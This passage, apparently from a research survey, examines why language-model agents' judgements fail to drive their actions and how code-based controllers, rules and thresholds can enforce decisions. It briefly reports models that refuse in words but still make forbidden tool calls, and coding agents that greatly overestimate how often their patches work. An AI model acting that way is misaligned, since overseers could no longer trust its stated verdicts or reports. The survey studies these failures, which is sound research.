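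Whether the model uses the decoded estimate matters less to a developer than to someone trying to explain what went wrong, because the comparison of payoffs holds either way. Producing the estimate may not even require a model. A simple linear formula applied to the payoffs and past moves inferred the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe, because the inference is mostly a matter of counting how often the opponent has played A.

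The prompt in these games also told the models to reply with a single letter, which left no room to work out expected payoffs. More recent models do better. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, would have gained from a best response to its own stated belief in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in a scratchpad before answering, and mostly lost the bias towards a letter. Sobotka and colleagues don't report the same payoff comparison for those two, so it is unclear whether a model that does the calculation in writing still needs code to make the choice.

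The calculation also requires payoffs that someone can write down. In The Chameleon, a player has to find a clue that convinces the others without giving the word away, and there is no payoff table that code could use to choose the clue.

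## Putting business decisions under rules in code

Organisations have written rules for many decisions, such as which requests need a manager's approval or in what order to run checks on a faulty phone. These decisions seem better suited to code than choosing a clue in a word game, because someone has already stated the right action or can assign a value to each outcome. In practice, using rules in code has worked almost perfectly for some of these decisions and worse than using the model alone for others.

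### A controller that overruled correct decisions

*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tests a controller that can replace a language model's decisions about organisational policy. The 600 tasks are split equally between answering questions about a policy, checking compliance, classifying risk and detecting conflicts between policies. For each task, the system retrieves passages from eleven short sample policies, and a small version of Google's open model Gemma 4 makes a decision such as "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review".

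In one version, code checks the citations and keeps an audit record but does not change the model's decision. The full version adds the controller, a program that reads the retrieved policy statements and the task details and can replace the model's decision with its own. Unlike the enforced rule for stopping a search, which carried out the model's own judgement, the controller makes a second judgement that takes priority over the model's.

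The controller changed 401 of the 600 decisions. It corrected 181 wrong decisions, made 137 right ones wrong, and replaced 83 wrong ones with different wrong ones. The net gain was 44 correct decisions, or 7.3 percentage points.

| Tasks | Audit only | With controller | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% | −8.7 |
| Compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% | +2.0 |
| Risk classification | 70.7% | 47.3% | −23.3 |
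| Conflict detection | 40.7% | 100% | +59.3 |

The whole net gain comes from the conflict-detection tasks. The expected decision was "needs review" on all 150 of them, so a program that always printed "needs review" would also have scored 100%. The result can't show whether the controller recognises a conflict.

On the other 450 tasks, the published figures imply that the controller changed 312 decisions, correcting 92 and turning 137 from right to wrong. Accuracy fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. The same model scored 50.4% with ordinary retrieval and without the audit or the controller.

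A rule that overrides a model helps only if it is right more often than the model when they disagree. In these 312 disagreements, the model was right 44% of the time and the controller 29%. The overall average doesn't show this because it combines tasks that suited the rule with tasks that didn't. If the controller had decided only the conflict tasks, total accuracy would have been 68.7% instead of 61.2%, although that scope was chosen with hindsight.

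Mohsenzadegan and colleagues likewise recommend such control only where code can express the policy precisely, for example when an action is explicitly prohibited, mandatory evidence is missing or escalation is required. They didn't test a controller that was selective in this way. They had studied errors on these same tasks while developing the system, which should have inflated the controller's scores, but it still did badly on risk classification.

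### Rules that code can apply

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) gives examples of precise rules for financial decisions. Code declines a case if it has a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, and escalates any case with an insider flag, whatever the score. Such rules decided about a third of the cases and left the rest to the model. Code can apply them without interpretation, but the flags and scores have to be right. *SOCpilot* (2026) tested models that propose responses to security incidents. Every observed violation was an action that needed approval, and code can check that requirement too.

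When facts and policies are already in a form that software can use, the model may add nothing. In *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a plain program passed all 1,700 reviews of this kind. Google's Gemini passed every IT and compliance review but only 85% of architecture reviews and 88% of general ones. But the program ran the same policy functions that defined the task, and it never had to find a fact in a document.

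Translating a written policy into rules can introduce errors. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to turn customer-service policies into rules that allow or block tool calls. One policy required authenticating the user before any action. The model's rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools used to authenticate the user, so no conversation could proceed. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop.

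A rule can pass such checks and still be wrong. In the domain Yu and colleagues used for development, one rule refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task without the rule. They found this rule by replaying the rules over old transcripts, which requires no further model calls.

They then tested the checked rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which support agents talk to simulated customers. Among tool calls that change something, such as a booking, the share that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The airline agent also made fewer of these calls, 116 instead of 353, but completed no fewer tasks.

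*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) varies how strongly code controls an agent. In one test, the agent runs a procurement project in which each step has prerequisites and should normally happen only once. Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without an error when it saw only the conversation, and 55% when it also saw an accurate checklist. The share rose to 84% when code showed it at each turn what the checklist implied, and to 98% when code also rejected invalid steps.

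Enforcement lowered performance on a different benchmark, where the agent has to notice from free text that something it intended to do is now due. The gate enforced a model's interpretation of that text, which was often wrong, as in risk classification. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the conversation alone, 0.72 with a checklist and 0.55 under enforcement. The gate refused about 22 of the agent's choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

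### Solving a support task in advance

A person or a model wrote each of these rules. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) instead computes a decision rule from past conversations. It starts from the premise that a support agent rarely writes the same message twice but repeatedly faces the same decisions. Telecom support suits this approach well. *PolicyGuide* (2026) classified 20 of the 21 requirements in τ²-bench's telecom support manual as steps in a workflow.

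Suppose a customer can't send picture messages. In a simplified version of the task, the cause is one or more of three faults: the customer is abroad with roaming off, the phone is in airplane mode, or its network setting allows only 2G. For each fault, the agent has one action that checks for it and fixes it. The agent can also transfer the customer to a human or close the conversation.

The first step is to reduce each conversation to a *state*, the few facts that the next action depends on. In this case, the facts are the checks made so far, what the customer reported, and whether picture messages work yet. Simple text-matching rules extract them, so customers who mention a trip in different words end up in the same state.

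The next step is to count outcomes in past cases and measure the cost of each action, here in customer turns. With eight past cases, the counts are:

| Check | Cases with this fault | Probability | Turns | Probability per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and roaming | 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Airplane mode | 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Network setting | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.25 |

An algorithm then finds the action with the lowest expected total cost in each state. In general, this cost V satisfies the equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

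V(x) = min over a of [c(x, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′)].

Here c(x, a) is the cost of action a in state x, P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that the action leads to state x′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation includes later costs, so an action with a low immediate cost that leads to a long conversation can be a worse choice than one with a higher immediate cost.

For the three checks there is a shortcut, which is to start with the highest probability per turn. The agent asks about travel first, then airplane mode, then the network setting. Over the eight past cases, this takes 21 turns. The four customers with the network fault need all three checks, at four turns each. Three customers have only the roaming fault and need one turn each, and the last customer needs two. The other five orders take 22 to 30 turns. (The shortcut is exact only when there is a single fault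 to find, but here it gives the best order.)

All of this happens before the agent talks to a new customer. During a conversation, a controller in the harness updates the state from each message. If the state determines what to send, such as a standard instruction or a tool call that enables roaming, the controller sends it without calling the model. If the customer asks something the rules can't parse, such as where to find a setting, the model writes the reply. The controller updates the state from that reply too, so it can take over again on the next turn. In the example conversation, the model writes one of the five replies.

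The controller also restricts what the model can do on its own turns. If the model tries to hand the customer to a human while useful checks remain, the controller holds the message back and prompts the model again, up to three times per conversation. Vatsa and Eiers call a model that runs inside such a controller a *Bellman language model*.

### Where the gain came from

The full telecom system has 14 checks and takes its probabilities from 1,175 training tasks. Vatsa and Eiers built three versions, and each later version fixed failures in the one before it. The table shows the third version's results on 114 new tasks, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

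| | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 33 | 20.9 |
| Qwen with controller | 109 | 1.5 |
| Opus alone | 110 | 16.9 |
| Opus with controller | 112 | 0.25 |

Opus's decisions left little room for improvement, so the controller's benefit there is lower cost. A conversation cost $0.49 without the controller and $0.012 with it. At that rate, a controller that costs $1,000 to build pays for itself after about 2,100 conversations.

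In 73 of its 81 failures, Qwen handed the customer to a human when there were still steps to try. On a task with the three faults from the example, it fixed the airplane mode and the network setting but never asked about travel, then told the customer that it had run out of standard steps. Vatsa and Eiers didn't record what Qwen judged when it handed customers over, so it may have overlooked the remaining steps rather than acted against its own judgment.

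A simulated coding task gives a more direct comparison of assessment and action. A model estimated the probability of each outcome, and an algorithm used the estimates to choose the moves. The average task took 29.9 minutes, the same as when the algorithm used the true probabilities. When models chose the moves themselves, tasks took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. As in the two-action games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the assessment was good enough to support a better choice than the model made. But a model that skips the calculation needed to find the best sequence of moves isn't contradicting its estimates.

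The calculated order of checks contributed little in telecom. On an earlier set of 114 tasks, Qwen with the controller solved 102 using the calculated order, 103 using the troubleshooting guide's order and 97 using a random order. Most of the improvement must have come from making every relevant check and not giving up early. A developer could probably get much of that improvement by running the guide's checklist in code, without estimating any probabilities.

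Better prompts also gave Qwen much of the controller's accuracy. On the same tasks, Qwen alone solved 31. It solved 69 when its prompt included the calculated order and the required procedures, and 99 when the prompt also included the exact wording of every message. With the shorter checklist and its reasoning mode on, it solved 103. Detailed instructions nearly matched the controller's accuracy here, although the search agents only partly followed a stated stopping rule. But Qwen still made 19 to 23 calls per conversation with these prompts, compared with 4.9 under the controller.

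The controller also worked on faults that were absent from its training data. On these tasks, Qwen succeeded in 97.8% of attempts with the controller and 67.2% without it. The checks came from the troubleshooting guide, so the controller still reached the right check, but later. A fault that the guide didn't cover would be a harder test. Language models played all the customers, and real customers may say more things that the text-matching rules can't handle.

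### Work with fewer repeated decisions

A solved rule can help more when more of the work consists of choosing among known actions. In a stock-ordering benchmark, where all of the work is of this kind, the solved rule scored 0.625 without any model calls, compared with 0.538 for the best published method.

Sorting failed software tests is also pure decision-making, but a simple rule did as well as the controller. Rerunning a failed test once and then escalating it to a person cost $13.23 per failure, compared with $14.16 for the controller, a difference that could be due to chance. In retail support on τ²-bench, the model alone succeeded in 66 of 80 attempts, and none of the three controllers that Vatsa and Eiers tried did better.

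The approach is least suited to tasks where the difficulty is in what the model writes. Vatsa and Eiers tested it on a coding agent that fixes faults in SymPy, a mathematics library. The state determined what to send on only 15–22% of the agent's turns. The best controller succeeded in 19 of 63 attempts, compared with 14 for the agent alone, but a one-line rule that stopped at the first passing test also succeeded in 19. An earlier controller only suggested when to stop, and the agent followed 6.5% of its suggestions.

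A company can estimate in advance which kind of work it has by replaying a draft controller over old conversations and counting the turns where the state would have determined the reply. In telecom, this was true of 98% of Opus's turns.

### Sending uncertain cases to reasoning

When a decision needs a model, a rule can still set how much computation the model uses. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* with a Korean business language model of 27 billion parameters. The model reads a written policy, a list of tools and a customer's request, then picks one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing fact, ask for confirmation, call one tool, call several, escalate or refuse.

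On policies like those in its training data, the model was correct about 94% of the time whether or not it reasoned first. It took under a tenth of a second to decide without reasoning and about nine seconds with it. But on 300 cases under unfamiliar policies, accuracy was 70.7% without reasoning and 88.0% with it.

One compromise is to reason only when the model is unsure. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses a common measure of confidence, the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer. Han and colleagues' system accepted a quick decision if its confidence met a threshold of 0.978 and otherwise sent the case to reasoning. It reasoned on half of the cases and got 85.7% right.

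Sending a random half of the cases to reasoning would have given about 79%, so the confidence signal was informative. The rule kept 15.0 of the 17.3 points that reasoning adds, falling only seven cases in 300 short of always reasoning.

The remaining loss is hard to remove because the model was often confident and wrong on unfamiliar policies, and no threshold can separate wrong decisions from right ones if the model is equally confident in both. Suppose it is 99% confident that it can answer a question from the policy text, when the answer actually depends on the customer's current account. That confidence exceeds the threshold, so the wrong action goes ahead. A threshold of 0.995 would catch this error, but it would also send more correct decisions to reasoning, and an error made with 99.9% confidence would still get through.

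Sending more cases to a second model doesn't always help, either. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) passed the cases where one model was least confident to another. For some types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20–30% of cases, and for one type, passing on any cases reduced accuracy. The second model has to be right more often than the first when they disagree, which is the same condition the controller in *Policy-as-Skill* has to meet.

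Disagreement between quick decisions may help find more of the confident errors. Han and colleagues compared several quick decisions made without reasoning and used their disagreement to predict whether reasoning would help. The AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.743 for confidence. They found this while exploring the same 300 cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

Their benchmark also suggests another way to divide the work, in which a model extracts the facts and a program chooses the action. A program produced the benchmark's correct answers by applying rules in a fixed order to a list of facts, such as whether the request is prohibited or how many tools it needs. Han and colleagues kept only cases from which two other models had recovered every fact correctly, so either of those models combined with the program would have scored 100%. They didn't try this with the business model,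 and most companies' policies don't come with a complete list of facts and a fixed order of rules.

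## Why the judgement does not settle the action

Code that applies a suitable rule to a correct assessment will choose the right action, but a language model can assess the situation correctly and still act wrongly. The seven cases so far don't share a single cause, and in some of them it isn't clear that the model had made the assessment.

| Case | Judgement measured | Usual error | Main models | Explanation the evidence favours |
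|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a search early | Stated, in the same output | Stops although the answer is missing | Granite 4 Micro | Unresolved: output order or the ambiguous word "stop", plus some misjudgement |
| Searching on | Side-channel and stated | Keeps using a source it called useless | Four open models (7–32B), Claude Haiku 4.5 | The action barely depends on the judgement |
| Asking the user | None in Sun's tests, stated in later ones | Acts instead of asking | Granite 4 Micro, LLaMA 3 8B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Poor decisions in small models, a tendency to continue in newer ones |
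| Calling a tool | Decoded and side-channel | Needless calculations, missing searches | Qwen3 and Llama (3–8B) | Poor self-assessment and perhaps a default tendency to call; contradiction unproven |
| Forbidden calls | Stated refusals, side-channel verdicts | Refuses in words but makes the call | GPT-5.2, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B | The refusal often comes too late, and an unwritten verdict hardly affects the call |
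| Buttons and games | Stated scores, decoded beliefs | Picks a familiar or habitual option | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B | Habits outweigh the calculation |
| Business decisions | Mostly none | Gives up early or misapplies a policy | Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 | Overlooked steps and misread policies |

The contradictions are clearest in the search and button cases, where the model wrote a correct judgement and then acted against it. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had to write a thought before every action. After writing that five results in a row were useless, three of the open models answered on at most 0.4% of questions and Qwen3-32B on 6%. In most of the other cases, the judgement came from a separate prompt or a probe, or the model wrote it after acting.

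### Reasons written before and after the action

In most language models, each token depends only on the text before it, so the order of the output limits what can influence what. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, write out the two possible orders for models that control cars and robots. If x is the prompt, r the written reason and a the action, a model that reasons first follows

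p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) · p(a | r, x),

and a model that acts first follows

p(a, r | x) = p(a | x) · p(r | a, x).

The probability of the action depends on the reason if the model reasons first, but only on the prompt if the model acts first, because no reason exists yet.

Suppose a model that acts first stops 90% of the time on the football question. What it then writes about the passages can support or contradict that decision but not change it. Now suppose it reasons first. In 80% of cases it writes that the answer is missing, and it stops in 30% of those. In the other 20% it writes that the answer is there, and it stops in 95% of those. Overall it stops in 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 43% of cases.

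This argument covers only the written reason. The model may have assessed the passages internally before it wrote "stop", and that assessment could have influenced the action even though the sentence could not. (In a longer run, a reason can also influence the next action, because the harness adds it to the prompt.)

Output order may explain Sun's football example, but it can't explain the search agents or the button presses, where the judgement came first. Experiments that vary the order also give mixed results.

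Reasoning that comes before an action can have a large effect on it, at least when the reasoning names an action. Lin and colleagues trained a driving model to reason about camera images before giving a navigation command. When they replaced its reasoning with a fixed text that didn't match the scene, its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false commands, fell from 72.1 to 11.8 out of 100. Reversing only the directions in the model's own reasoning lowered the score to 16.8. On a separate path-planning task, the mismatched text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

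This influence didn't improve the decisions. A version trained to decide first and explain afterwards scored 74.5. Its training also differed in other ways, so a fairer comparison is a model trained on an equal mix of both orders, which scored 71.7 when it reasoned first and 74.0 when it decided first. Reasoning did help a weaker version with less driving training, raising its score from 63.7 to 68.9.

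*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) found that asking for the justification before the verdict had only small effects on fact-checking accuracy. Three models judged 500 real-world claims from evidence in the prompt. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points for both LLaMA 3.1 8B and LLaDA-8B, and fell by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B.

Only the LLaMA result isolates the effect of the order in which the verdict and justification are written. Qwen3-8B had its reasoning mode on, so it could reason before writing either one. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which can fill in the positions of its output in any order, so the two equations don't describe how it writes. LLaDA settled the verdict within the first few steps even when the prompt asked for the justification first. When Devasier delayed the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%.

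Answering first clearly helped in one image task. In Hoque and Hossain (2026), *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, a model sees an image with three plausible statements and has to pick the true one. Putting the answer before the explanation cut errors from 9.2% to 5.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 14.2% to 8.2% for one with 3 billion. In the larger model, the new order changed 39 of 500 answers, correcting 29 and making eight wrong. Hoque and Hossain's explanation is that a model can end up choosing a false statement if it reasons about it first.

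Results on hard mathematics point the other way. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 competition problems. It solved 60% when it could reason freely, but only 10% when the interface forced it to submit its answer as a function call, because it then wrote nothing except the call. It solved 59% when it had a separate round of reasoning before the call. The experiment tests the effect of removing room to reason more than the effect of the order itself. But many agents act through such calls, so forcing an immediate call could also remove the reasoning they need to choose well.

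I take these results to mean that reasoning first helps when a model has to work out the answer in steps, and can hurt when it can read the answer off its input. Finding the best button by formula takes steps, like the mathematics. Checking whether a passage contains an answer is probably closer to the image task, so asking for the reason first might not have fixed the football example.

### Whether the model decides before it reasons

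A model can also choose an action before it starts writing, in which case the reasons it writes before acting come too late to affect the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues argue that this happens with tool calls. They used a probe to predict the model's decision before any reasoning, and it had an AUROC above 0.9 for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks that test whether a request needs a tool. The probe's prediction at this point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

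But the decision may be predictable from the prompt alone, for instance when the tools obviously don't fit the request. A high score is evidence of an early commitment only if it is higher than the score of a classifier that reads only the text.

Steering flipped 7–79% of the decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. In one run, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could set the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play songs when it was unsteered, but when steered, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

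These flips show that the direction affects the decision. But Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so the model may not have decided before it began to reason. On one benchmark, the strongest push towards a call flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning and 29% without, so some of the effect seems to build up during the reasoning.

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B reads the start of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. The paper compares its probe with a classifier that reads only the text.

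| Version of Qwen3-8B | Text only | Probe before any output | Probe after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, reasons first | 0.631 | 0.664 | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned to output only the decision | 0.621 | 0.997 | – |

The figures are AUROCs. Before the ordinary model reasoned, the probe did barely better than the text alone, so there was little sign of a decision. In the fine-tuned version, the decision was already detectable at the end of the prompt. The 0.976 is less informative than it looks, because at that point the probe may be picking up what the model has just written.

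Mendi and Bent therefore also compared the model's decisions after only the first half of its reasoning with its decisions after neutral filler of the same length. The partial reasoning moved the model modestly but reliably towards the decision it made with its full reasoning.

When a model decides therefore depends on its training, and probably also on how obvious the choice is. The maze player that Okcu and colleagues studied is an intermediate case, since it typically decided halfway through its reasoning. An early decision doesn't necessarily contradict the model's assessment, because it can be based on an equally early assessment. It mainly explains why later reasoning that reaches a different conclusion might fail to change the action.

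### When judging and doing are different tasks

Some gaps between judgement and action appear because researchers compare two tasks with different requirements. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent must find the charge and establish that it is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund.

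Each of the 100 cases had two versions. In the judging version, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action, and only had to say whether the action was permitted. In the doing version, it had to find the evidence, work out the action and carry it out.

| Model and harness | Judging | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 95% | 52% |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 97% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 99% | 33% |

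All the proposed actions were valid, so an agent that approved everything would have scored 100% on judging. In a separate check, however, all three set-ups rejected 24 out of 24 invalid actions, so they were not approving everything.

The gap of 43 to 69 points is not evidence that the agents contradicted themselves. An agent that pays a refund without checking may never have judged whether it should pay, even though it judges well when given the evidence. The scoring is also strict, since a correct refund counts as a failure if the agent did not first establish every required fact. Lin and colleagues say that the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

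In a closer comparison, the agent received the proposed action in both versions and only had to find the evidence and decide. Judging was then better by 5 to 13 points in six of the eight set-ups with enough data. In the other two, it was 22 points better and 10 points worse, but the weaker version in each produced many replies in an invalid format. These scores count only the decision, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, much of the original gap seems to have come from having to construct and carry out the action.

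In the main tests, on ten set-ups, 37–67% of agents' attempts to act in single-action tasks came before they had all the evidence. When agents did have all the evidence, nine of the ten set-ups got 93–100% of the cases right. Most failures on these tasks therefore happened before the agent had a complete basis for a judgement.

One result looks more like a real gap between judgement and action. In 43 cases, Lin and colleagues made a decisive record unavailable, and three set-ups still acted in 66 runs, about half of their total. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent had queried the tool that should have supplied the record. But it is unclear whether the agent identified the record as missing before acting, or how it interpreted its absence.

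Oddly, the agents acted much less often when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. Perhaps the assurance made them notice that the record was missing, although a general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

### Confidence that does affect the action

A model's judgements seem to influence its actions at least some of the time. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that confidence in an answer helps to predict whether GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B decline to give one.

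Kumaran and colleagues first had the models answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. For the second, they showed the model its answer in a separate pass and asked how likely it was to be right. This stated confidence is a side-channel judgement, in the terms used here. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and told the models to choose it if they saw no clearly correct answer.

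Both measures predicted abstention in all four models, and each added information that the other lacked, although stated confidence was the worse predictor of whether an answer was correct. A judgement from a separate prompt can therefore help predict what a model will do, even when the judgement is poor.

The link is loose, however. The curve that Kumaran and colleagues fitted for GPT-4o, with the difficulty of the question held at its average, is roughly

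P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − 0.77) / 0.20)),

where c is the rescaled confidence. At a confidence of 60%, the model abstains about 70% of the time. At 77% it is as likely to abstain as to answer, and at 90% it still abstains about a third of the time. A fixed rule with the same threshold would always abstain below 77% and never above it.

Giving GPT-4o a confidence threshold in the prompt didn't make it follow that threshold exactly. Kumaran and colleagues told it to abstain if its confidence was below a given value, which they varied from 0 to 100%. When its measured confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%. They had told it to rate its confidence without writing the number down, so it may have used a different estimate from the one they measured.

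Steering Gemma moved its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. I find this weaker evidence about confidence than the paper's title suggests. The steering vector was derived from the difference between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, and the model abstains when that difference is negative. The vector may therefore affect the action directly, as well as the confidence behind it.

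Abstaining competed with four answers for the same token, so anything that made those answers less likely made abstaining more likely. A verdict of BLOCK does not affect the choice between tool calls in this direct way. This difference may explain why the result seems to conflict with the weak causal link that Chen and colleagues found between safety verdicts and tool calls.

### A judgement among other influences

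A simple equation shows how a judgement can influence an action without determining it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w · j.

Here p is the probability of the action, and j is 1 if the model judges that the situation calls for it and 0 if not. The weight w is how strongly the judgement influences the action. The term b covers everything else that makes the action more or less likely, such as habits from training, the wording of the prompt or the order of the options.

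Suppose a search agent has b = −4 for stopping and w = 2. It stops 1.8% of the time without the judgement that its source is useless, and 11.9% of the time with it. The judgement makes stopping more than six times as likely, but the agent still keeps searching 88% of the time. If the harness always takes the model's most likely action, the agent never stops.

A correct judgement can fail to determine a model's action because w is close to zero or because b is too large for an ordinary w to overcome. Llama's preference for the letter A in Sobotka and colleagues' games is an example of a large b. The near-perpendicular directions that Cheng and colleagues found would suggest a small w, if their probe really measured a judgement. Missing state is a different problem, because then j itself is wrong.

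The search agents provide the best evidence for telling the two apart, because Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each additional judgement. One more judgement of "useless" made the three smallest models slightly less likely to answer when unaided, but 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to answer under the enforced rule. Telling these models about their budget changed b in the equation, so they answered more often, but it did not change w.

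Reasoning can also act mainly on b. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, when the ordinary model should have stayed silent, it spoke 98.9% of the time without reasoning and 23.2% with it. When it should have spoken, it stayed silent 2.6% of the time without reasoning and 57.9% with it. Reasoning mainly made the model less ready to speak. A developer who looked only at the unwanted interruptions would have thought the model had become better at judging when to speak.

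## Choosing a signal, a rule and a way to enforce it

When a habit or the wording of a prompt outweighs a model's judgement, code outside the model can still act on that judgement. The developer must choose a signal, a rule that turns it into an action, and a way to enforce the rule.

### The action with the highest net value

Sun gives a general form for the rule. In context c, the system takes the action a in F(c) with the highest utility

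U(a, c) = R(a, c) − Σ λₖCₖ(a, c).

F(c) is the set of actions that the hard limits allow. R is the expected reward, each C is a quantity to keep low, such as money spent, delay or the user's time, and each weight λ converts that quantity into units of reward. If a second of delay is as bad as losing 0.01 points of reward, the delay from a five-second search subtracts 0.05 points.

Hard limits belong in F because a large enough reward would outweigh any finite penalty on a forbidden call. In Sun's calendar test, a failed booking removed "book" from the available actions for the next turn, even if another attempt looked promising.

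Sun's three experiments use thresholds and if-then branches without calculating a utility. The formula is still useful for working out the assumptions behind a threshold.

### A threshold for stopping a search

Suppose a system can stop or fetch one more round of passages. Let p be the chance that the present evidence suffices, q the chance that one more round repairs a shortfall, V the value of success and k the cost of a round. Stopping now is worth pV. Searching once more and then stopping is worth

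pV + (1 − p)qV − k,

because the extra round helps only if the evidence was insufficient. The system should therefore continue when (1 − p)qV exceeds k, and stop when

p ≥ 1 − k/(qV).

If, for example, q = 0.5 and k = 0.1V, the threshold is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. Sun's retrieval test used the same threshold but did not derive it this way. If k is only 0.02V and q is still 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.96. If k is 0.1V but q is only 0.1, the threshold is zero, and the system should stop however poor its evidence is.

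That last case resembles Sun's hard questions, where the search engine could not retrieve the right passage within the budget. The explicit versions kept searching because p stayed low, even though q was close to zero.

A broken search tool also lowers q. Suppose an agent judges 45% of a working tool's results useless and 99% of a broken tool's, and the tool is initially as likely to work as not. After two useless results, the chance that it works is 17%. If one useful result would complete the answer, q is 0.17 × 0.55, or about 0.09. After a third useless result, it is about 0.05. With p = 0.4 and k = 0.05V, the agent should search again after the second useless result and stop after the third. (Zhang and colleagues had the harness wait for five, but their success measure did not charge for searches.)

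The threshold depends on assumptions that can fail. One is that the next round's gain is enough to decide whether to continue. If a question needs two facts from separate searches, the next round may have no chance of completing the answer, while two rounds together have a 60% chance. Two rounds would cost 0.2V and gain up to 0.6V, but the rule stops before the first.

It also assumes that extra text does no harm. If another round makes sufficient evidence insufficient with probability h, perhaps by adding a misleading passage, the threshold becomes (q − k/V)/(q + h). With h = 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

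### When the estimate is too high

The threshold also requires a calibrated p, meaning that the evidence suffices in 80% of the cases where p is 0.8. Suppose a judge outputs 0.85 when the true chance is 0.5. The rule stops because the estimated gain from another round, 0.15 × 0.5V = 0.075V, is less than the round's penalty of 0.1V. The true expected gain is 0.5 × 0.5V = 0.25V, so stopping loses a net 0.15V.

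Models can greatly overestimate how often their own patches work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents review patches written by the same model and estimate the chance that each patch worked. On 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of its patches worked. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% on average, and 27% of its patches worked.

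If a model is overconfident by a consistent amount, code can correct its estimates. A standard recalibration removed nearly all of GPT's calibration error. But recalibration can't fix estimates that don't separate good patches from bad ones. The AUROC was only 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. After recalibration, nearly every patch would get a similar estimate, so the rule would lead to the same action nearly every time.

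Telling the reviewer to look for bugs raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but lowered it to 0.55 for GPT. With 100 tasks, all of these changes could be due to chance. The more careful review also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

Agreement between models isn't a safe substitute. Before any work had started, the three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

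### The value of information

The quantity (1 − p)qV is the *value of information* of one more search. Sun cites Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) and an earlier textbook by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer for the idea. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to questions an agent could ask a user. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best action after hearing the answer, minus that of the best action now. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and acts if no question's value exceeds its cost.

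Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants a 30-minute meeting and a 30% chance that they want an hour. The right booking earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none. Booking 30 minutes now earns 7 points on average, and booking after asking earns 10, so asking adds 3. If the penalty for asking is 1 point, the assistant should ask.

A question is useful only if some answer could change what the agent does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer can change what the agent is authorised to do as well as what it believes. So asking for permission can be worthwhile even when the agent already knows what the user wants.

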